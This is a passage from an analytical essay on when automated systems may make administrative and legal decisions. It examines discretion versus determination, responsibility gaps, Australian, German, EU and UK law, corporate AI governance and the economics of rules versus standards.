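In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) considered four possible grounds for a general right to have a human decide: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning about individuals, and wider effects on society. He concluded that none of them justifies such a right.

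Huq's reply to the appeal to dignity is a difficulty for Susienka's argument. In a system that handles huge numbers of people, such as welfare, a human decision may mean that a powerful stranger goes through your failings, ranks you quickly and perhaps takes a dislike to you. An impersonal process may be easier on your self-respect. Susienka could answer that a hurried official fails in a duty the official could have met, whereas a machine cannot meet it at all. But that answer does little for a claimant whose case will go to a hurried official. The respect argument supports giving people a proper hearing, which costs far more than just having a human make the decision.

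Insisting on people can also make the results worse. In 2018, under pressure from the community, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who then chose the pipes had a far lower success rate. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq imagines an appeal system for grades that is used mostly by wealthy parents. If they persuade fallible reviewers to raise grades that were correct, the appeals will add errors instead of removing them. He proposes that reviewers look at how the whole system performs, and that people have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

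That right is useful when there is a fact to predict. If a tool rates each pipe in a group as 70% likely to be defective, the city can dig them up and see whether about 70% are. An agency cannot check the fairness of a waiver in this way. Huq says that nobody should use machines for ethical or otherwise morally charged judgements, so his view on waivers is close to Robbins's.

However, Huq based that limit on what machines could do in 2020. Cox (2026) observes in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that machines can now imitate moral reasoning, so one could reply that people need only a better decision, whoever makes it. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* draws that broader lesson from Huq's article. Solove and Matsumi (2024) resist it, arguing that automated decisions often rely too heavily on quantifiable factors, which can change the nature of the decision. A judgement about whether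 it is fair to recover a debt might become a calculation of the debtor's spare income.

People affected by decisions also have an interest in consistency, which the third premise leaves out. If a debtor's result depends on which official she gets, she has the same grievance as the man sentenced in the harsher courtroom, even if the official hears her patiently. She might reasonably give up the hearing for a model that treats everyone alike. The four premises include her claim to a responsible person but not her claim to equal treatment, and the two can conflict.

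### A judge who tosses a coin

Cox thinks that both sides of the debate about AI judges have overlooked normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do. The designers of a driverless car might know exactly whom it would hit if it turned and still not know whether it should turn.

Many defenders of human judges say that a judge can explain a decision and a machine cannot. They want an explanation that justifies the decision and truthfully reports how the judge reached it. Cox argues that even a conscientious judge often can't give one. In Cox's imaginary case, Turner sees an empty driverless car speeding out of control towards a crowded junction. She hacks into it but can only steer it to the right, where it hits a cyclist called Primo, who sues her. Judge Mann gives a probability of one half to each of two theories of how he ought to rule. On the first, Primo can recover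 damages because Turner used him as a mere means of saving others. On the second, acting to save the public is a complete defence. On both theories, the right answer is obvious and a mistake would be serious.

| Ruling | If the first theory is correct | If the second theory is correct |
|---|---|---|
| For Primo | Right | Obviously wrong |
| For Turner | Obviously wrong | Right |
| For Turner, admitting to a coin toss | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong |

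The first two rulings look equally good to the judge, so it is rational to toss a coin. Suppose it favours Turner. If the judge admits to the coin toss in his written opinion, the ruling will be wrong on either theory, because neither allows a coin toss in this case. He therefore gives only the legal arguments for Turner, which are not what decided the case. Cox concludes that requiring explanations to match the real reasons does not favour human judges. Hiding the coin toss also prevents the debate about it that Posner hoped for, since nobody would know it had happened.

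The example depends on both theories treating the answer as obvious. Cox argues that the problem also arises with less even odds and with subtler methods than a coin. But an official who finds a waiver finely balanced can say so, and add that she gave the debtor the benefit of the doubt, without contradicting herself, because everyone agrees that the rules leave the matter to her. Judge Mann's published reasons are also useful because a higher court can reject them and lawyers can hold him to them in the next case. If that is enough, a machine's published reasons could be useful in the same way. The third premise then has to rest mainly on an entitlement to someone who can reconsider and bear consequences.

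Normative uncertainty also undermines the reply that people need only a better decision, because that reply assumes someone knows what "better" means. Designers who don't know usually have to pick an objective and build it in. Cox objects that this ignores what is at stake if they pick wrongly. Suppose an agency thinks it 60% likely that it ought to recover every debt the law allows, and 40% likely that recovering debts from poor families is a grave wrong. Give a mistaken waiver a badness of 1 and a mistaken recovery a badness of 10. For a poor family, recovery then has an expected badness of 0.4 × 10 = 4, and a waiver 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. A program built on the likelier view would recover the debt every time. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can compare wrongs across moral views like this, but a program that follows only one view gives the other no weight.

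Cox doesn't rule out letting machines decide, and engineers are already working on systems that remain uncertain about their objectives and can answer "I don't know". Cox would ask how many cases a single choice should cover. A driverless car has no time to deliberate in an emergency, so its makers probably have to choose a rule for many crashes in advance. A court's purpose, however, may be to confront hard cases as they come. Cox has no general answer, but the question suggests a reason for keeping people involved that is unrelated to explanations. Someone who decides case by case can learn from a later case that she was wrong about earlier ones.

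### Choosing, answering and paying

The fourth premise is that present machines cannot give reasons, reconsider or bear consequences. It has become harder to deny that they can do something like the first two. Goetze describes students who could get a favourable loan despite having no credit history. A student can mention her studies to a bank's adviser, but not to an automated system that cannot take in the information. A language model can read whatever she writes and change its answer. The bank would still need to test whether the model changes its answers for good reasons, but such testing is possible.

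Whether a machine can bear consequences is a separate question. Alrawashdeh follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson in connecting responsibility with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. It can make sense to resent a person who punches you, but not a cat that bites you, because the cat has no grasp of moral reasons. Alrawashdeh thinks computers will never grasp them either, unless they become conscious and can feel pleasure and pain. Law has a related difficulty. Bryson (2019), in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that it depends on persuading humans to behave in certain ways. A fine may persuade a company's managers, but it can't persuade their software. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) report in *The Testimony Gap* that most critics who have considered the matter conclude that a human being must always be responsible for a machine's actions.

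When an automated system makes a decision, it may be unclear which person is responsible for it. Writers on computer ethics call this the responsibility gap. Goetze explains that, on the usual view, a person is responsible for something only if she controlled the actions that caused it and was in a position to know what she was doing. When a bank's system refuses a loan on its own, perhaps nobody controlled the refusal, and if the system is unpredictable, nobody could have foreseen it. Many people also helped build, buy and run the system, so each may deserve only a small share of the blame. According to *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026), the law does not yet deal adequately with this problem, although AI agents already advise patients and generate legal documents.

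The responsibility gap is narrower than it looks, because the bank controlled whether to use the system and knew that it would sometimes be wrong. Institutions are already responsible for their rules and for what others do on their behalf. An employer can be liable for a clerk's mistake, and a minister may have to answer in parliament for a letter she never saw. Goetze cites a 1990s proposal by the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum to make software developers strictly liable, so that they would have to pay for harm even if they had done nothing wrong. Goetze would add a duty to take responsibility, as parents do when their child misbehaves. Parents apologise, explain and put things right, though they neither controlled nor foresaw the act. Developers and the organisations that use their systems could do the same, and could replace any system whose decisions they cannot explain.

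A person can be responsible for a decision by being liable for it, by having to answer for it, or by having made it. Suppose an agency lets a model decide waivers, the model refuses one, and the claimant loses her home. The person who has to compensate her is liable. The person who has to explain the refusal, listen to her and correct it if necessary answers for the outcome. But nobody made the choice, because nobody considered her case and settled on refusal. Different people can bear these responsibilities. Parents who pay for a window their child broke are liable without having chosen to break it, and a new minister answers for choices made by a predecessor who no longer has to defend them.

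| Kind of responsibility | Could an organisation meet it? | Does it need a human being? |
|---|---|---|
| Being liable for the outcome | Yes, and it can usually pay more than an employee could | Only for penalties such as prison |
| Answering for the outcome | Yes, through staff who have the authority to change it | Yes, but not necessarily the one who made the choice |
| Having made the choice | Yes, if its members consider the case and settle it | Yes, before the outcome takes effect |

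The agency can compensate the claimant even if no official ever read her file. But to answer for the refusal, it needs an official who can consider the case afresh. This official cannot report how a colleague weighed the claimant's circumstances, because no colleague did, but they can weigh the circumstances themselves. If they then uphold the refusal, it becomes their decision. Signing the model's answer without looking at the file would not make it theirs.

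The four premises therefore support a weaker conclusion than people draw from them. The claimant must be able to reach a person with the power to decide her case, but that person need not be the first to decide it. Susienka's argument goes further, because someone can bear the weight of a grave decision only by making it. That seems a good reason to have a person decide whether a family loses its home, provided the person has time to do it properly.

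There is also a practical reason to involve a responsible person from the start. If a model decides and officials answer for its decisions only on request, only claimants who complain reach an official, and the wealthy parents Huq describes show that they may not have the best cases. A claimant who doesn't know that the rules allow a waiver may assume the refusal was calculated from the rules and never ask anyone to answer for it.

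## How agencies, firms and courts draw the line

An agency that wants to leave its decisions to people must first identify which of its judgements are decisions. Benefits law mixes decisions with determinations, often in the same sentence of an Act, and a programmer who turns that sentence into software may not notice that it gave someone a choice. Australian officials have had written advice on this since 2004. Lawmakers and companies elsewhere draw the line differently, and some of their tests don't depend on whether the question is open to judgement.

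### Finding the discretion in a statute

Most Australian federal agencies used some kind of rules-based software in 2004, according to CIO's *Government review finds humans better experts than software*. That year the Administrative Review Council, which advised the government on administrative law, published 27 principles for using it. The Council distinguished between systems that help an official make a decision and systems that make one alone, which it thought would generally suit only the parts of a decision that involve no discretion.

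The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025) still starts from this view. It is a guide for agencies that first appeared in 2007, and the Ombudsman revised it in March 2025 with the privacy regulator and the Attorney-General's Department. "Elements" is the important word, because it means that an agency should classify each step of a case separately. The guide tells agencies to map the path to each decision and look for steps that involve judgement or discretion. It lists four signs in the wording of a law:

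- the law gives the official a range of options;
- it says that the official "may" do something;
- it sets a broad standard, such as "fit and proper person" or "public interest";
- it requires the official to be satisfied of something before acting.

According to the guide, the facts alone do not determine the result in any of these cases, because the official must decide how much weight to give them. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises officials who commission new laws, adds other examples, such as whether to begin an investigation and whether someone has made reasonable efforts.

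A map of Australia's debt waiver might look like this:

| Step | What the law asks | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the debt | What the payment formula gives | Calculate it |
| Honesty | Whether the debtor knowingly gave false information | Collect the records and point out conflicts |
| Special circumstances | Whether there are any besides financial hardship | List possible factors, and warn the official if hardship is the only one |
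| Waiver or write-off | Which is more appropriate | Explain the difference |
| Amount | The official "may" waive all or part of the debt | Record the official's reasons |

Only the calculation is a determination from start to finish. Whether the debtor lied has a correct answer, but the official may have to work it out from conflicting accounts. The last three steps leave the official real choices. An agency that divides the steps this way could automate the calculation and give officials a screen to help with the rest. The Ombudsman's guide recommends that the screen break the judgement down into factors, require written reasons and state expressly that the final decision is the official's.

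The four signs are only a first check. A law may require an official to be "satisfied" that a claimant is 67, but a birth certificate is enough to establish that. Courts sometimes read "may" as requiring an official to use a power once certain conditions hold. But "living with a partner" contains none of the signs, and two careful clerks could still disagree about a couple who share a flat but not a bank account. An agency would find more cases like this by giving the same file to several people than by searching the Act for particular words.

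An agency can also lose a discretion through the questions on a form. If an online waiver request has boxes for illness, bereavement and homelessness but no space for anything else, the official won't learn that a debtor's employer gave her false payslips, even though the law allows the official to consider it. The guide warns about narrow questions and labels, and recommends deriving both from the legislation. It also suggests linking each of the program's rules to the section of the Act it implements, so that a reviewer can check whether a "may" has become a "must".

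### When a discretion becomes a fixed rule

An official who applies a fixed rule instead of exercising a discretion "fetters" that discretion, and a court can set aside the result even if the rule is sensible. In *Green v Daniels* (1977), the law entitled people to unemployment benefit if the head of the social security department was satisfied that they were out of work, willing to work and looking for work. The department had told its staff to treat school leavers as ineligible until the summer holidays ended, so it refused a sixteen-year-old who had left school and was looking for a job. A judge of the High Court of Australia held that the department could not substitute a fixed date for the test in the Act.

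Agencies can still have policies. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), a British ministry had discretion to give companies grants for new equipment, but it refused grants for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. Lord Reid accepted that a ministry with a great many applications might have a policy so precise that it could be called a rule, as long as it was always willing to listen to someone with something new to say.

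An agency may therefore settle ordinary cases by rule, as long as someone who can make exceptions will listen to an argument for one. A conventional program cannot consider such an argument, so it would apply the £25 limit to the cylinders and to every other case, including ones the ministry had never imagined. *The new machinery of government*, the NSW Ombudsman's 2021 report to the New South Wales parliament, concluded that if automation leaves officials unable to exercise genuine discretion, or if they stop exercising it in practice, the system conflicts with the Act that gave them the discretion and its outputs are unlawful.

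A language model is harder to accuse of fettering, because it could read a long letter about gas cylinders and grant an exception. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, argue that AI systems, however sophisticated, rely on patterns in data and can rarely assess individual circumstances with any nuance. They offer no tests of current models to support this. Even a model that could assess them well would still need a law, or at least a lawful arrangement, giving it the power to decide. The Ombudsman's guide says that courts have not yet settled whether a person has to exercise every discretion, and advises agencies to get outside legal advice before automating any.

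### A disability scheme that automates discretion

Australia has moved beyond the Council's position in one area. By late August 2026, Parliament had passed new laws for the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities (NDIS, 2026). The Australian Department of Health's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the Bill would let the scheme's chief executive use a computer program to exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgement or form a state of mind. The Bill confusingly calls these "evaluative determinations", though most of them are decisions. Brennan and colleagues report that in 2024, 46 provisions in Australian Acts let computers make administrative decisions, but they knew of none that expressly covered discretion.

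Before the program can handle a discretionary decision, the chief executive has to make a formal document that lists circumstances and the outcome that follows from each. The program applies that list and does not exercise judgement. In the memorandum's example, the outcome is always yes if circumstance A, B, C or D is present, and no if E, F, G or H is present. The program refers anyone who fits none of these to a person. Each circumstance has to be objective enough for a program to detect, and the chief executive has to be satisfied that the list reflects how he or she would decide. For instance, the program might approve a claim for equipment if the item is cheap, appears on an approved list and matches the claimant's existing plan.

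In a listed case the program makes a determination, because the document supplies the rule that the Act lacks. The chief executive made the choice when writing the list. This seems fairly harmless for the first four circumstances, since someone who asks for a cheap shower chair and gets it has nothing left to argue. But a claimant in circumstance E might have the kind of new argument that Lord Reid had in mind, and the program would still refuse her, because it refers people to an official only if they match nothing on the list. She would then have to seek a review, if the law gives her one, or persuade the chief executive to replace the program's answer. The example also leaves open what the program should do with someone who is in both B and F.

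Brennan and colleagues would generally keep discretion with people, except where automating it unambiguously benefits the person affected. They complained in May 2026 that every example in the government's explanatory memorandum involved rejecting a claim. The revised version of August includes the approval of cheap equipment. They also objected that only the chief executive, in person, could replace a program's answer with a better one. Every request would pass through one office, and staff who noticed an obvious mistake could not fix it. A chief executive who is personally responsible for thousands of automated refusals will not have time to reconsider many of them, though the Department counts the chief executive's personal duties as a safeguard.

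Parliament tightened some surrounding rules. One amendment requires the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start (Australian Department of Health, *Changes to NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for future generations) Bill 2026*, 2026). The department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists later Senate changes on matters such as fraud, debt recovery and round-the-clock care, but none on automation. A general law may follow. The government has asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) proposes a mandatory framework in response to an earlier scheme that raised unlawful debts.

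### A letter that nobody meant to send

The disability legislation treats everything the program does as the chief executive's own action. Parliament had good reason to state this explicitly, because in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) the Federal Court of Australia had to consider whether a computer-generated letter contained a decision at all.

Mr Pintarich owed a large amount of tax, plus interest for paying late. In December 2014 the tax office wrote that it would accept a lump sum of about $839,000 by the end of January, and that this figure included the interest. He paid it, but the tax office then told him he still owed the interest. An officer had typed some details into a template, and the computer had generated a letter whose wording went further than the officer intended. Nobody at the tax office had considered whether to waive the interest.

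Two of the three judges held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The letter was an outward act, but no such mental process lay behind it, so the tax office had made no decision and could still claim the interest. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change when technology allowed decisions without human mental input. He also thought people could not rely on official letters if an agency could disown one by proving what its officer had been thinking.

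The majority accurately described what happened inside the tax office, where nobody had weighed anything. But Mr Pintarich could see only the letter, and he bore the consequences of the mistake. The same reasoning could hurt someone who receives an automated refusal, since an agency might argue that there is no decision for a court to review. Huggins (2021) asks whether a body of law based on human decision-making can fit computerised government, and reports that scholars disagree. On Justice Kerr's view, a court can hold an agency to its letter while accepting that nobody chose the contents, and it need not believe that computers think.

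Lawmakers can avoid the problem by stating in an Act who is taken to have made a program's decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells drafters to name, by job title, a natural person with ultimate responsibility for an automated decision, although it also allows them to name an organisation with its own legal personality. This gives the claimant somebody to appeal against. Such a provision would not have helped Mr Pintarich, because no Act had authorised a letter template to forgive interest.

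The explanatory memorandum also describes provisions that need no decision-maker, real or nominal. If an Act itself produces an outcome, for example by ending a payment on the claimant's 65th birthday, a computer may carry it out without special authority. These provisions, which Australian drafters call "self-executing", are the purest form of determination.

### Openness in Germany, effects in the European Union

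Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue an administrative act, such as a permit or a refusal, entirely by automatic means, but only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment".

German lawyers use "discretion" for a choice between outcomes, as when a law says that an authority may order an owner to repair a building. A "margin of assessment" is the freedom to judge whether the conditions for acting exist. An examiner grading an oral exam has one, so a court will check the grade for bias and procedural errors but will not regrade the candidate. Most vague words in German statutes give the authority no such margin. For example, an authority can stop someone from running a business for being "unreliable", but a court will then judge for itself whether he was.

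German law therefore treats "unreliable" as having one correct application in each case, much as Dworkin would have done. Section 35a allows that judgement to be automated if another law permits it. But two good officials could easily disagree about a builder who is honest with his customers and years behind with his taxes, and the wording of the law would not settle it. The German test depends on whether the courts will defer to the official, not on whether the rule and the facts fix the answer. It is narrower than the test in the Australian guide, which would count a broad standard like this as a sign of discretion.

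Section 35a also does not cover German tax offices and social security agencies, which have their own provisions on full automation. These provisions allow it only if there is no reason for an official to deal with the individual case, so spotting unusual cases matters more than classifying the question in advance.

European Union law takes another approach. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. It makes no difference whether the question was open. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law permits it and provides safeguards, or if she explicitly consents. In the first and last of these cases she can ask for a human being to intervene, give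 her side and contest the result. The tests therefore give different answers about the same piece of work:

| Who does what | Administrative Review Council (2004) | Test in section 35a | Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program refuses a pension because the claimant is 66 | Generally suitable | Allowed if another law permits it | Restricted, but a law with safeguards can permit it |
| A program refuses to waive a debt | Generally unsuitable | Not allowed | Restricted, but a law with safeguards can permit it |
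| An official refuses a waiver after weighing a program's advice | Suitable | Not fully automated, so outside the test | Usually outside the restriction |

Unlike the other tests, Article 22 protects the 66-year-old against the risk that the program has the wrong birth date and she loses months of income before anyone notices. But it also lets a government automate waivers by passing a suitable law, even if no rule defines which debts are fair to recover.

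"Usually" in the last row reflects a December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to banks. A bank refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse applicants with poor scores. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

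A credit score is a prediction, and the bank sets the threshold for lending, so in that sense SCHUFA was right that the bank decided. But the Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank how the score worked, and the bank did not know. The ruling put the duty to explain the score on the company that could do so. In 2025 the same court added that an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles behind the check, and that a copy of the formula would not be enough.

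Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, argue that public authorities in the EU can make even AI-based decisions meet the demands of the rule of law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already replaced a general restriction on significant automated decisions with a general permission. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, contest the result and reach a person. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which would include many disability claims. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and an official merely clicking "approve" would probably not count. Lord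 Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, said in a speech that public authorities seem certain to use AI more and more often, and Sales (2025) counts even a simple computerised decision tree as automated decision-making. British courts will therefore presumably have to decide what "meaningful" requires.

From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require organisations to say in their privacy policies what kinds of substantially automated decisions they make that significantly affect people, and what personal information they use in those decisions. This adds a test based on a decision's effects to Australia's existing test of whether the decision involves discretion. The new duty will cover both the pension refusal and the waiver.

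### Ambiguity and risk in companies

Companies rarely have legislation that uses the word "may" to mark which decisions are discretionary. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from the research centre MIT CISR, offers them a matrix that sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how unclear the data leave the answer, and risk is how bad a wrong answer would be and how hard it would be to reverse.

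| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | Routine: automate, with a person watching for patterns | Consequential: automate within limits, with a person handling exceptions |
| **High ambiguity** | Exploratory: let people experiment with AI | Strategic: people lead and AI supports them |

Most of the examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents at work in early 2026. Selecting customers for an advertising campaign is a routine task there, and an agent has cut the time it takes by 60%. Marketing staff also use AI to suggest campaign ideas, which is exploratory because they can discard a bad idea before anyone sees it. Customer service is consequential. Agents resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in the company's app, but the company's leaders ruled that an agent must never give a wrong price. Balancing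 demand and capacity on the network is strategic. An agent recommends how to manage power use, and people decide how to trade cost against reliability.

One NZ gives every agent a named business owner who is accountable for its results. For an agent that reconciles financial records, the owner was the chief financial officer, while a more junior finance leader looked after it day to day. This resembles the Australian practice of naming an official, except that One NZ also expects the owner to monitor and improve the agent.

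MIT CISR based the matrix on thirty interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. Such interviews are a reasonable way to learn how senior people describe their own arrangements and which distinctions managers find useful. They cannot show that companies that use the matrix make fewer mistakes, because nobody compared them with companies that don't. The interviewees were leaders in technology, data, governance and strategy, and members of their teams. Customers who had disputes with the agents might have described the risks differently. The briefing was also unlikely to dwell on failures, because One NZ approved its own material and companies pay for the centre's research.

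Some of the examples also fit their categories badly. MIT CISR puts the question of whether an AI agent may act for a customer, such as by upgrading her plan, under "consequential", a category meant for decisions with low ambiguity. Upgrading the right plan at the right price is a well-defined task, but whether to let software do it is an open question. One NZ's leaders had to choose how much risk to accept and who should bear it. MIT CISR's use of "ambiguity" also covers both predictions, which better data would improve, and choices between values, which it would not settle.

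Even so, risk is a useful addition, because a test based on openness alone would treat all determinations alike, however much harm an error could do. Suppose one program calculates the interest on small refunds and another cancels benefit payments when a claimant's recorded income passes a limit. Both apply a clear rule, and both get 1 case in 1,000 wrong because of bad records. If each handles 500,000 cases, the first will make 500 trivial errors, while the second will leave 500 households without income. An agency could sensibly let the first run unattended and have someone contact each household before the second cancels its payments.

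Low stakes can also justify automating a decision that no rule settles. An agency choosing between two equally polite reminder letters, for example, could defend sending either one. If every such open choice required a person, an official would have to pick the letter for each debtor, which would be absurd when so little is at stake.

The size of the harm in one case can be misleading, though, because a program repeats its mistakes. A $12 error hardly matters to most people, but repeated in two million payments it adds up to $24 million. The Ombudsman's guide warns about this and says that, before switching a system on, agencies should plan how they would find and correct large numbers of errors. It also calls for closer scrutiny of decisions that could do serious harm than of those whose effects are brief and easy to reverse. The Australian approach therefore already uses risk to decide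 how carefully an agency should proceed, but not to decide which questions are open.

The two measures call for different remedies. More testing and better records will make a risky determination more likely to be correct, but a risky decision may have no correct answer to test for, so the agency needs a person with the time and authority to make the choice. The matrix also doesn't specify whose risk counts. MIT CISR describes high risk as a significant financial, operational or reputational impact. A family could lose its home because an agency wrongly refused a waiver, even if the agency lost no money or reputation, so a public agency that borrowed the matrix would have to measure the harm to the claimant as well.

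### Two systems with narrow limits

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that runs private alternatives to court, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handled only construction disputes that could be decided on documents alone, and both sides had to agree to use it. The system summarises each side's claims and lets the parties correct its summary. It then analyses the evidence and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final award.

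Even within these limits, the system has to make some decisions as well as determinations. A contract may require a builder to finish within a "reasonable" time, and two good arbitrators could disagree about whether a six-week delay was reasonable after a wet spring. But the limits remove some of the hardest parts of the job. Nobody has to judge whether a witness is lying, and everything that matters should be in the file. The disputes are also mostly about money, which one side can pay back if the parties later agree that the award was mistaken.

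Consent also matters a lot. An arbitrator's power comes from the parties, so they can agree to a process that a state could not impose on them. Two building firms in a dispute have alternatives that a benefits claimant does not. But American courts seldom overturn an arbitration award for a mistake of law, so the human arbitrator may be the last person able to correct one. The Association expected the system to make cases quicker and cheaper, but those savings would not measure whether the awards were sound. It could learn more about that from a blind comparison with experienced arbitrators.

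Canada's immigration department instead limits automation by outcome. In 2018 it began using software to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India, and it later extended the system to other countries. The software identifies straightforward applications and finds those applicants eligible, but it does not refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. An officer still checks for other reasons to keep the applicant out, such as a criminal record, and makes the final decision. Officers assess the eligibility of all the remaining applicants themselves.

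Eligibility depends partly on whether the officer is satisfied that the visitor will leave Canada when the visa expires. By the signs in the Australian guide, this is a discretion because it depends on a state of satisfaction. It is also partly a prediction, so software trained on past cases can help. The department has picked out the applications that officers would very probably approve and left every possible refusal to a person, without turning the whole question into a rule. This is close to the exception that Brennan and colleagues would allow.

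The department has reported that this speeds up routine applications. Applicants who are approved quickly have little to complain about, and those with unusual cases can still explain them to an officer. But if the software learned from officers who were readier to trust applicants from rich families, similar applicants will go to the front of the queue, and everyone else will wait longer and face closer questions. Under a rule that allows only approvals to be automated, this would not count as harm, because no machine has refused anyone. An officer who knows that the software did not approve an application may also read it with more suspicion than it deserves.

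## Rewriting open judgements as rules

Lawmakers in Germany and Australia mostly ask whether a machine may make a judgement in its existing form. An agency can also change the judgement, as the US Social Security Administration did when it used receipt of food assistance as a proxy for hardship in its waiver test. This replaced part of a standard with a rule that a computer can apply, which turned part of a decision into a determination.

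### When a rule pays for itself

Choosing between a rule and a standard is partly choosing when to work out what the law requires. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules usually take more work to create, because their drafters have to settle the answers in advance, while standards usually take more work to use. An official has to work out what counts as "special circumstances" each time a debtor asks for a waiver, and the debtor has to guess before deciding whether to ask.

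Suppose an agency spends *R* on writing a rule, *r* each time it applies the rule, and *s* each time it applies the existing standard instead. Over *n* cases the rule costs *R* + *rn* and the standard costs *sn*, so the rule is cheaper when

*n* > *R* / (*s* − *r*).

Suppose *R*, the cost of rewriting the judgement as a rule, is 500,000, including drafting, consultation and software. If an official's time on each waiver costs 50 and a check of the records costs 5, the rule pays for itself after about 11,100 cases. An agency that handles 2,000 waivers a year would have to keep the rule for about five and a half years to break even. If Parliament redesigned the benefit after four years, it would have cost the agency less to have officials keep deciding each case.

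Conventional software mainly lowers *r*. If a clerk applies the rule by hand at a cost of 20 per case, the break-even point is about 16,700 cases. A program that does it for 5 lowers this to about 11,100. The program doesn't change *s*, because it can't apply a standard. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) warned that automation would give rules "a huge, and often decisive, advantage" on cost and convenience, whatever results they produced. It also reported that technology specialists in Massachusetts had talked officials out of benefits policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate.

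Language models can reverse this effect, because they can read a debtor's letter and apply the standard to it. If a model cuts *s* from 50 to 6 and *r* stays at 5, the rule saves only 1 per case and needs 500,000 cases to break even, which would take 250 years at 2,000 waivers a year. If *s* fell to 5, the rule would never break even. An agency would then have little reason to write a rule only to save officials' time.

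AI may also make rules cheaper, since a model can help to draft a rule and write the code for it. If *R* fell to 50,000 and *r* to 1, with *s* at 6, the break-even point would be 10,000 cases, slightly below its starting point. AI therefore weakens the economic case for rules only if it lowers the cost of applying standards by more than it lowers the other two costs. We don't yet know which cost will fall furthest, and the answer will probably differ between a waiver and a building permit.

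The calculation so far also counts only the agency's costs. Kaplow gave equal attention to the people subject to a law, who are more likely to act on a rule because they can find out cheaply what it requires. Suppose each debtor spends 20 on advice to learn where she stands under the standard, and nothing under the rule. With the agency's 6, the standard then costs 26 per case, and the rule pays for itself after about 23,800 cases instead of 500,000. Debtors could save the 20 by describing their circumstances to the agency's model before they apply, but this helps only if the model gives the same answer when an official later describes the case in different words.

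There is another reason to write the rule down, even if doing so saves nothing. If copies of one model answer nearly alike, as GPT-5 did when asked about breaking contracts, debtors will in effect face a rule that nobody has drafted, published or voted on.

### An exact strike zone

Major League Baseball recently rewrote an often-disputed judgement. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box above home plate, and a ball if it didn't. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. The rulebook has long defined the zone in words, so under the rules every call was a determination, but umpires enforced a different zone. According to the league's guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), the umpires' zone was more rounded than the official one and more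 generous to pitchers.

Since the 2026 season, a batter, pitcher or catcher who disagrees with a ball or strike call can tap his cap or helmet to have a tracking system check it. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right. To offer this, the league had to define the strike zone exactly, which took several attempts.

The league first used the three-dimensional box in the rulebook, but curving pitches nicked its edges and produced inconsistent calls. The league then tried a flat zone at the front of the plate, but slow curveballs clipped it before landing in the dirt, and the system called them strikes "even though no one who watches baseball would agree", according to the guide. The league moved the zone back to the middle of the plate. Michigan Public (2025) reported that officials also lowered the zone after players complained that it was taller than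 they expected. The league changed the height criteria several times during three years of minor-league trials, according to its *Looking ahead to MLB's new Ball-Strike Challenge System*.

The final zone is a rectangle 17 inches wide that runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. For a six-foot batter, that is 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. As the league's statistics site Baseball Savant (2026) explains, the old zone depended on the batter's stance when the pitch arrived, so crouching made it smaller. Now only standing height counts. Independent testers measure every batter without shoes, and a research institute checks the measurements for signs of manipulation.

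The league rejected precise versions of baseball's strike zone, including one taken from its own rulebook, because they didn't match what players and spectators recognise as a strike. Nobody had written that shared understanding down, but the league tested every written definition against it. An agency converting a standard into a rule can do the same by running each draft rule on old cases and looking for results that experienced people find absurd. Baseball had years of trials and thousands of games for this, and few agencies could run tests on that scale.

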